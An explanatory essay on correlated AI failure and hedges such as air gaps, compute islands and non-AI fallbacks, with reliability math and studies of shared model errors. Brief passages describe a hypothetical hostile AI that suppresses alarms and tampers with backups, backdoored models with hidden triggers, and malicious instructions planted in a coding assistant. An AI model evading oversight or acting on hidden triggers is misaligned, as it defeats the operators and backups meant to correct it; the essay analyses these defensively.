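# Geographic and infrastructural isolation as a hedge against correlated AI failure

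## Correlated AI failure and the kinds of isolation proposed against it

AI failures are correlated when systems that depend on AI fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Such failures become more likely as banks, utilities and government offices come to rely on the same few AI models, cloud companies and networks. One proposal is to isolate some systems by disconnecting control equipment from outside networks, building data centres that can run on their own, and keeping staff who can do the work without AI. These measures are hedges because they cost money in normal times but limit the loss if a correlated failure occurs.

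An electricity utility might forecast demand with an AI model and keep a backup control room in another town in case fire or flood closes the main one. The backup runs the same software, and the software vendor answers support calls with an assistant that runs on the same model. Suppose that one winter, after an update, the model starts to underestimate evening demand on very cold days, and the main control room schedules too few generators. The operators suspect a local fault and move to the backup, where they get the same low forecast. They call the vendor, whose assistant finds nothing wrong with the numbers. Neither the backup nor the vendor's support catches the error, because both depend on the model that made it.

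The case is invented, but utilities already use AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several systems at once, including a system and its backup. Suppose each control room fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both rooms fail on the same day about once in ten thousand days. If every failure comes from the model they share, they fail together on one day in a hundred, and the second room adds no protection. The underlying condition, in which many users rely on the same or very similar models, software or providers, is usually called monoculture.

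### Four types of failure

The cold-weather error is a shared defect, in which every system keeps running but is wrong in the same way. This can happen even when users have bought different models. prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the leading models have similar architectures, overlapping training data from the internet and increasingly similar fine-tuning methods, so one flaw could appear in rival companies' products. The essay's examples support this argument only weakly, because the excessive agreeableness of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the unprompted political remarks of xAI's Grok each affected one company's model. Researchers have begun to measure how often rival models make the same mistakes.

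The second type is the loss of a shared service. The model is sound, but the data centre, cloud provider or network that delivers it goes down, and forecasts stop for everyone at once. The outages of November 2026 were of this type. An attack can have the same effect. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the US advocacy group ARI, recounts Iran's March 2026 strike on Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Unlike many shared defects, a lost service is easy to notice.

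In a spreading compromise, an attacker gets into one system and reaches others through the connections between them. ARI gives the example of Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that programmers install in their coding software. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Some compromises lie dormant. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes models with hidden backdoors that appear to work normally until a trigger activates them. Copying such a model to a safe place also copies the backdoor.

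The last type is a hostile AI, a system that acts to defeat the people and backups that could stop or replace it. In the utility's case, the model would give low forecasts and either suppress the alarms that might send operators to the backup or tamper with the backup beforehand. Unlike a bug or an outage, a hostile AI would look for the backup, so even a backup with a long good record against outages has not been tested against this threat. Human attackers can also search for the backup, so the history of cyberattacks is a better guide here than the history of breakdowns, though still an imperfect one.

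### How far institutions depend on AI

The best figures come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey the British financial firms they regulate. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the firms, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). More results appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. About 80% of firms have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms say they understand their third-party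 systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

These numbers are rough because they come from about 100 firms reporting on themselves. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), third parties supplied a third of AI uses, but comparing that figure with the newer one doesn't give a clear trend because the earlier figure covered all uses and the newer one covers only the most important systems.

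There is less evidence for energy and water, where regulators are still surveying how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every way they use AI, citing a "growing dependency". Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes some known uses. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, applies AI to customer service, inspections and the early detection of equipment faults, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. Most of this is advisory work that a utility could probably do without for a few days, though forecasting is more closely tied to operations.

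ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week.

However, most firms' reliance on AI in early 2026 looks fairly shallow, even though use is widespread. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A firm like that could lose AI for a day with little disruption. But the executives' hours leave out AI that runs inside fraud checks or network defences, where a sudden loss would do harm. The case for a hedge therefore rests on the smaller number of functions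 that rely deeply on AI, and on how reliance is changing.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, focuses on how AI and infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. It argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while AI itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications to run. This mutual dependence can make a short failure last longer. For example, a blackout can shut down the data centre running the model that grid operators would have used to restore power. ARI notes that large data centres concentrated in one region can also destabilise its power system, because their protective controls may disconnect them during a grid disturbance and suddenly remove a large amount of demand.

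Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or to reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They conclude that operators and governments should build in resilience now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. Kolasky makes a similar argument about AI's own supply chain in *From Code to Concrete*, which calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI because how far a failure there could spread is poorly understood.

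The Carnegie paper compares a model failure at a bank, which might give a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cause a power outage. The comparison is fair for a single failure at one bank, but the difference in severity shrinks when failures are correlated, because a faulty update from a common supplier could lead many banks to miscalculate risk on the same day.

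### Four meanings of isolation

Strictly, isolation is the ability to disconnect from other systems and keep operating. In proposals for AI resilience, the word covers at least four properties: distance, network disconnection, different technology and the absence of AI. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others, though people often assume it does.

Distance is the easiest kind of isolation to obtain and the easiest to overrate. Even data centres hundreds of kilometres apart send their traffic through a small number of internet exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. ARI adds that fibre cables, power lines and transport routes often share the same corridors, so one storm or construction accident can cut all of them. Distance protects against a local fire, but two networks are physically separate only if they share no active equipment.

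A system disconnected from the network can also still have the fault. If the utility copies its forecasting model onto a server with no outside connection, the copy will underestimate demand on cold evenings just as the original does. prue raises a version of this problem for national security. Contractors such as Palantir build commercial AI models into products for sensitive government settings, and those products may carry the models' habits and blind spots, however well an agency guards its network.

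Using different technologies should help with shared defects, and many financial firms appear to use a mix. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators across 151 jurisdictions. Among the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Those shares total 168%, so many firms must use more than one developer's models. But the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80% of the same firms, and a firm that runs two models on one cloud loses both when that cloud goes down. Most advanced AI also runs on Nvidia's chips, as prue notes.

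The protection gained from diversifying hardware depends on what differs. As a precedent, prue cites the US Department of Defense, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component. This protected the military against the loss of a factory, but two factories making the same component would still reproduce any flaw in its design.

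Freedom from AI is the hardest of the four to verify, because a team may depend on AI indirectly. The utility could train a team to dispatch repair crews by telephone, with paper maps and no AI systems. But the team's calls would still travel over a communications network, and according to Pendleton and colleagues, AI is becoming essential to protecting such networks. The team may also work in the same building as the utility's other staff.

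### Three hedges and five conditions

One of the three hedges that have drawn most of the attention is air-gapped infrastructure, which has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only on carried media such as USB drives. Air gaps are usually proposed for operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Interest has grown as attackers have started using AI. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition that draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, describes attackers using AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The coalition wants operational resilience to become a central aim of US AI security policy. Its programme is broader than air gaps and includes more use of AI in defence.

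A compute island is a data centre that can run AI or other essential computing for a stated time without outside networks, providers or grid power. The rationale is that some functions will soon be unable to operate without AI, so the AI itself needs a protected place to run. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority because data centre interruptions can put vital national functions at risk.

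A non-AI fallback assumes that no AI system is available or trusted, and consists of the people, procedures and tools that can deliver a service without one. The organisers of the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, on AI-powered cyber threats to life-safety functions, expect that effective solutions "will often come from non-cyber-oriented approaches". Part of a fallback can be mechanical. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international technical guidance on placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

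Whether any of these would work in a given failure depends on five conditions.

1. The hedge does not share the fault. The utility's second control room fails here, for all its distance. An air-gapped copy of a defective model fails here too.

2. The failure cannot reach the hedge. Updates, maintenance laptops and common staff accounts are all possible routes, and a hostile AI would try to find more. A hedge can be free of a fault on Monday and import it with Tuesday's update.

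3. It can run alone for long enough. What counts as enough varies enormously. A cloud outage may call for hours, but ARI warns that a strike on a specialised substation or large transformer could take a data centre offline for months, and that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power.

4. Someone can activate it in time. That person has to notice the failure, have the authority to switch, and have a switch that works. Sharma and Pursiainen would accept high AI autonomy in infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over control promptly. They also list the obstacles: some grid-balancing decisions take milliseconds, which is too fast for any human, and in slower crises stress and information overload degrade people's judgement. Noticing may be harder still. ARI cites a review of 74 studies in which human oversight weakened once an automated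 system had offered an answer. With a silent defect nothing goes dark, and the hedge may sit unused while the damage accumulates.

5. It can help the rest recover. A generator that keeps one hospital lit may satisfy all the other conditions and do nothing for the city around it. A control room with a sound forecast could send usable schedules to its neighbours. To do so it has to reconnect at some point, and a compromise that is still active elsewhere then has a way in.

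## Theory: how much a separated backup can reduce joint failure

A second control room that runs the same faulty forecasting model adds no protection, while a fully independent one makes losing both rooms a hundred times less likely. Most real backups fall between the two, and reliability engineers describe where with a single number, the beta factor.

### The beta-factor model

Take two units, such as the utility's two control rooms, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. Rausand and Lundteigen's engineering lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe a model that K. N. Fleming proposed in 1975. It splits each unit's failures into a share β, which comes from a cause that disables both units, and the remaining share, 1 − β, which occurs in each unit separately.

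Both rooms can therefore go down in two ways. A common cause can occur, with probability βp, or each room can happen to suffer its own failure on the same day, with probability (1 − β)p multiplied by itself. Together:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The sum counts a few days twice, but the error is negligible when p is small. With p = 0.01, or one failure in a hundred days, the results are:

| β | Common cause | Separate failures | Both fail | Roughly |
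|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | once in 10,000 days |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 0.0002 | once in 5,000 days |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0011 | once in 900 days |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | once in 100 days |

If one failure in a hundred has a cause common to both rooms, the risk of losing both is twice what it would be if they failed independently. If one in ten does, the risk is eleven times as high as under independence.

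Adding identical backups shrinks only the second term. With β at 0.1, a third control room lowers the risk of losing all of them from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and a fourth lowers it by less than one in a million. No number of copies can push the risk below βp, which here is 0.001. Two rooms with β at 0.01 have about a fifth of that risk. A utility that already has one backup therefore reduces its risk far more by making that backup different than by buying another like it.

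The floor assumes, as a simplification, that a common cause always disables every unit. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), most nuclear plant operators have moved to models in which a common cause can disable two units out of three. The handbook still allows the beta factor where data are scarce, as they are for AI.

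The simplification matters more in large groups. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares several failure models for systems of 30 components, all set to give the same β for any two components. In the mildest scenario, the first failure disabled between 1.05 and 1.91 components on average, depending on the model. In the most severe scenario, the range was 1.94 to 15. A β measured on pairs can therefore describe a utility with two control rooms quite well, but it can't determine whether two banks or fifteen would fail together.

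### What separation does to β

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, which is what the units share that exposes them all to the root cause. They list ten coupling factors: the same design, hardware, function, software, installation staff, operating and maintenance staff, procedures, interface, environment and location. Moving a backup to another town removes the shared location and perhaps part of the shared environment, but the other eight factors can remain.

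Humphreys's 1987 checklist, reproduced in the slides, gives a rough estimate of β from eight factors. The worst marks on all eight give a β of about 0.30. Changing only the mark for separation from worst to best lowers β to about 0.25. The weights are expert judgements about industrial equipment, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but they show that engineers expected little from separation alone.

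Because β is a sum over causes, the gain from each kind of separation can be calculated, here with invented figures. Suppose the utility's β is 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from hazards at the site, such as fire and flooding, and 0.06 from the forecasting model. Moving the backup to another town would cut the risk of losing both rooms from 0.0011 to about 0.0007. Leaving it next door but giving it a different model would cut the risk to about 0.0005. Doing both would cut it to 0.0001.

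Typical industrial values of β do not apply to copies of an AI model. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist that yields values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment. Two copies of one model that receive the same data will usually make the same mistake, so β for that kind of defect is close to 100%. Analysts who know of such a dependence do better to model it explicitly and use β for the causes they cannot list.

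Nuclear plants provide some evidence that separation helps. The NRC counted 341 common-cause events at US plants from 1989 to 2021, and only about 10% involved similar equipment in different reactor units. Until better estimates exist, it now tells analysts to multiply their common-cause parameters by 0.1 for failures across units. A tenfold cut in β would lower the probability that both control rooms fail from 0.0011 to 0.0002. However, the NRC calls its review preliminary, and its database records events unit by unit, so events that affect more than one unit are easier to miss.

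The same handbook describes a case in which using different technologies gave less protection than it seemed to. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had feedwater pumps with two kinds of drive, electric motors and steam turbines, so that a fault in one kind would not disable the other. In 1998 the packing failed in both kinds of pump because the pumps had similar parts.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many records are needed to estimate the rate of shared failures. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.1% of failures disable both pumps. Among failures with an environmental cause, the figure is about 3.5%. These estimates draw on decades of pooled reports from many plants, and new records are becoming scarce. US plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 but only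 about three a year in 2017–2020. For now, any β for an AI backup is mostly a judgement.

### How many independent systems a group is worth

For a larger group, statisticians often use the average correlation between pairs of systems, ρ. It is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. N systems then have an effective number of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The share of systems that are down at any moment fluctuates more when failures are correlated. The effective number is the number of independent systems that would produce the same amount of fluctuation in that share.

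If ten water companies use AI to control chlorine dosing and their failures have a correlation of 0.25, they are equivalent to 10 / 3.25, or about 3.1, independent companies. Twenty such companies are equivalent to 3.5 and a hundred to 3.9. The number always stays below one divided by the correlation, which is 4 here. Halving the correlation would make the original ten equivalent to 4.7, more than any number of companies could reach at the old correlation. Panels of AI judges seem to have the same kind of limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 counted as about two.

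For two units that rarely fail, ρ and β are nearly equal. The chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), which comes to 0.00109 when p is 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, almost exactly the beta-factor result. With ten units, the average correlation no longer determines the chance that all fail, because the same average could come from rare disasters that hit all ten or from frequent failures among three or four of them. An effective number of 3.1 therefore doesn't mean that losing all ten water companies is as likely as losing three independent ones. A government planning for the loss of every water company at once needs to know how likely the rare disasters are, which the effective number doesn't show. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) similarly warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number for their AI judges measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote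 will be.

### Five conditions as a chain of probabilities

The calculations so far have treated a backup as useful whenever its own equipment works, but a working hedge must meet all five conditions. Given that the main system has failed, the chance that a hedge delivers its full benefit is the product of five probabilities, one for each condition: no shared fault, no route for the failure to reach the backup, enough time running alone, timely activation and help with recovery. Each is the probability that its condition holds if all the earlier ones do.

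The following numbers are illustrative. If each of the five links has a probability of 0.95, the hedge works in 77% of main-system failures. If the failure is silent, like the low demand forecasts, and operators notice it in time in only one case in five, the probability of activation falls to 0.2 and the hedge works in 16% of cases. Improving the other four links to 0.99 raises that to only 19%, while improving activation to 0.6 raises it to 49%. The product of the five probabilities can never exceed the probability of the weakest link. Any break-even comparison of a hedge's cost with the losses it prevents should use this product rather than the quality of the backup equipment.

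Multiplying the probabilities in the chain gives an exact result, even when the links depend on one another, but only if each probability is conditional on the failure and on the earlier links. Figures from ordinary times can mislead. Operators who switch to the backup in 95% of announced drills might switch far less often when nothing looks wrong, or when the program that would normally raise the alarm runs on the faulty model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) similarly advises developers of systems built from several AI agents not to multiply the reliabilities of components that share a model, because those components fail together much more often than the multiplication implies.

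If the switch fails one time in ten when operators need it, the utility loses service on at least 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of days, however good the backup is. That is the same floor as a β of 0.1. When several AI systems run all the time and a program combines their answers, an error in that program can spoil any answer, not only those given after a failure. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three AI models read the official hazard statements for chemicals and combined the answers by majority vote. The vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. They calculated that a voting program that failed on 5% of tasks would largely erase the group's advantage over the middle model. Adding models would not fix this, because the whole system fails at least as often as the voting program does.

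### Separate groups that can restore one another

In ecology, the argument for modularity relies much more on the fifth condition, helping the rest recover. Some butterflies live in small groups in separate meadows, and a storm or a plant disease can wipe out any one group. The species survives because a few butterflies occasionally fly from an occupied meadow to an empty one and start a new group. Ecologists call such a set of groups a metapopulation.

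Separation alone would only delay the loss of every group. Suppose ten groups never exchange members and each lasts ten years on average. If their losses are independent, the last group disappears after about 29 years on average. With a hundred groups, it takes about 52 years, so having ten times as many groups less than doubles the time.

A species can survive if it resettles empty meadows fast enough. In the simplest model, each group sends out settlers at rate c, who start a new group if they reach an empty meadow, and each group dies out at rate e. The share of occupied meadows levels off at 1 − e/c when c is larger than e, and otherwise falls to zero. If e is 0.1 a year and c is 0.3, about two-thirds of the meadows stay occupied. If c is 0.05, the species dies out everywhere, however many meadows it started with.

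For institutions, resettlement might mean that an unaffected bank processes payments for one that is down. This suggests judging a set of isolated systems partly by how quickly the survivors can restart the others. A sealed backup that nobody else can use cannot help the other systems recover.

The analogy has two weaknesses. The model assumes that groups die out independently, but a shared AI defect would make failures correlated. It also treats settlers as harmless, whereas reconnecting institutions can introduce a compromise, so the useful rate of recovery depends on how well people can check what they reconnect.

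### Tight coupling and linked networks

A beta factor needs a cause that someone can identify or at least count. Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* concerns accidents that have no such cause, in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, summarises his argument that complexity and tight coupling make such accidents inevitable. Complexity makes it hard to predict how failures will combine, and tight coupling leaves little time or spare capacity to catch an error before it spreads. Jackson argues that AI agents will make both worse because they behave unpredictably, act fast and are often added to systems that were already complex. Jackson concludes that societies should plan for "normal AI accidents".

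In Perrow's view, isolation helps mainly by loosening the coupling, because a plant that can disconnect gains time. But a backup can also add complexity, since it needs data links, synchronisation and a switch, and each of these can fail in new ways. A telephone and a paper map may therefore be safer than a second automated system. Perrow's argument is qualitative, however, so it cannot be used to tell whether an inevitable accident will happen once a year or once a century.

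Models of linked networks can estimate how far failure spreads, but they rely on strong assumptions. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node, or point in the network, depends on one partner in the other network. The calculation starts by removing some nodes at random, along with their partners. Any node cut off from the main body of its own network then stops working, and so does its partner. Losing the partner may cut off more nodes in its network, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

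The linked pair is much more fragile than a single network. If nodes have four connections on average and the wiring is random, a single network keeps a working core until it has lost about 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair also fails abruptly, unlike a single network, whose core shrinks gradually. Just before the pair collapses, about 31% of the original nodes still work, and slightly more damage leaves almost none working, so its operators might get little warning.

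The result is relevant to data centres and power grids, which depend on each other, but the model leaves out the batteries, spare suppliers and staff able to take over by hand that soften this dependence in practice. A data centre with its own generators would remove one of the dependencies that drive the collapse, at least until the fuel ran out. The model supports such independence in principle, but it can't show how much a real grid needs.

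Links between networks can also protect them from large cascades. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models electrical load as grains of sand that land on nodes at random. A node that holds too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. When two such networks were joined, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70% as the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from almost nothing to about 7.5%, because the other network absorbed the excess load. Above that share, the chance rose again because load came back across the links, and because the links let the whole system carry more load, which made larger cascades possible.

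The best level of connection depended on what the owner wanted to prevent. Complete isolation minimised the smallest cascades but made the largest ones more likely. The best level also differed between networks of unequal capacity. In one simulation it was about 5% for the weaker network and 30% for the stronger, so their owners might never agree on one. A level that suited one network could still make the worst cascades across both networks larger.

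The 7.5% figure is not a reliable guide for engineers, because the model moves load like sand rather than electricity and its networks are identical and randomly wired. How far the general finding applies to AI depends on the type of failure. When a cloud provider goes down, other providers can absorb its customers' work, so some connection should help, up to the point where the extra demand overwhelms them too. A defect or malicious software doesn't weaken as it spreads to more systems, so a connection helps only with recovery, and the ability to cut it matters more. Both papers model networks with fixed links, so neither tests the connection most isolation proposals describe, which operators use in normal times and cut in an emergency.

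### When someone chooses the targets

All of these calculations treat at least part of the damage as random. The beta-factor model multiplies the probabilities of two separate failures as if they were independent, Buldyrev and colleagues remove nodes at random, and the sandpile model drops grains at random. This assumption fails when an attacker deliberately targets both control rooms.

Suppose, for illustration, that a capable attacker targets both rooms on one day in a thousand and has a 50% chance of defeating each. If success against one room doesn't change the odds against the other, both fail on 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 of days, or one in 4,000. That is a thousand times the estimate of one in four million obtained by treating each room's failures, which occur on 0.0005 of days, as independent. The independent estimate is too low because the attacker targets both rooms on the same day. If the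 method that defeats the first room always defeats the second, the joint risk doubles to one in 2,000. If the backup requires a different method and the attacker could defeat it only one time in twenty, the joint risk falls to one in 40,000.

An attacker who secretly disables the backup first and then waits would also make the failure record unreliable for estimating β, because the record would show no failure until both rooms went down.

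The chain of conditions is similarly affected when the threat is an attack rather than an accident. An accident hits the five links in whatever state they are in, so their average strength matters, but an attacker can search for the weakest link and needs to break only one. If a hostile AI were searching, a figure of 0.95 for each link would be too optimistic, even if data from decades of outages supported it.

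## Experiments: do different AI systems fail together?

The utility could give its second control room a forecasting model from another company, hoping that the two models would make different mistakes. Whether this works depends on how often models from different developers fail on the same inputs. Several research groups have measured this.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this question long before modern AI. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions and take the majority answer. The gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar data and decided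 whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once.

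Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models, using five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they appeared across languages and tools.

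Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. The remaining third failed on about 415 tests each, slightly more than the average single program, so the benefit depended on which programs were in the trio. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI-written software, describes another study with a similar result. In that study, mixing models gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

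### Wrong answers that rival models share

The largest comparison of AI models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used exam questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The first dataset covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

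Models from the same company agreed more often, by about seven percentage points in the first dataset and two in the second. More accurate models were also more alike, even when they came from different companies. This matters because institutions that can afford it will tend to buy the most accurate models. When both models in one pair, from Google and the company Writer, were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

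A disagreement between two models can warn operators that at least one of them is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose flap controls ran two separately written programs and disconnected if the results differed too much. Operators could similarly run two forecasting models and step in when the forecasts diverge, but they would get no warning if both forecasts were too low by the same amount.

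Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used AI to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job, so the figure overstates the effect of shared errors, but it shows that firms may get little variety from choosing their models separately.

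Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

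so independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. So even if the utility's vendor runs its support assistant on a different model, the assistant might still approve the bad forecast.

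### How much a second model adds

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Meta model bet on which of two answers to a quiz question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which by the effective-number formula makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies did no better. Models from four different developers had a correlation of 0.40, at which ten forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

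The same correlations can be used to estimate how much a single backup would help. Suppose each model is wrong on 30% of questions. When the first model is wrong, an independent second model would also be wrong 30% of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, typical of different models in this experiment, the figure is 58%. With a correlation of 0.70, typical of copies, it is 79%. A model from a different brand is therefore a useful backup, but much less useful than an independent model would be.

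Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity between copies to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The comparison measured copies of the same model, so it does not show that preference training makes rival developers' models more alike. The quiz focused on popular misconceptions, which may have raised all the correlations.

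Studies of other tasks also found that models tend to fail together. When 15 models answered questions about Colombian law, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models. Choosing varied models may not help much either. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity repeated the same wrong answer only slightly less often than equally capable groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

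Most of these experiments used small or older models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in June 2026. In a smaller set of 15, the average error correlation on a mix of subjects was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so switching developers made little difference.

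All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen's estimate from the correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%, so pairwise figures can understate the risk that a whole group fails. But 17 problems is a small number, and any mistakes in the answer key would also look like failures by every model.

The test format also mattered. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in multiple-choice and written-answer form. In the multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. When the models wrote their own answers, they all failed on the same ten questions (12.7%). Utilities and banks rarely give their models a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together in practice. They may also overstate how often models give identical wrong answers, since a written answer can be wrong in many more ways.

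Lower error correlation between models does not always mean fewer joint errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, using pairs drawn from 15 models. Simple classifiers read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Joint errors depend on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, so a utility that chose a less accurate model for variety could be no safer.

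Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. For example, an operator asks two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. This check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the test, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. It cannot catch consistent errors, such as a demand forecast that is always too low.

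### Similar models or hard questions?

Forecasting studies come closer to the utility's problem, but their correlations are hard to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. However, Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were.

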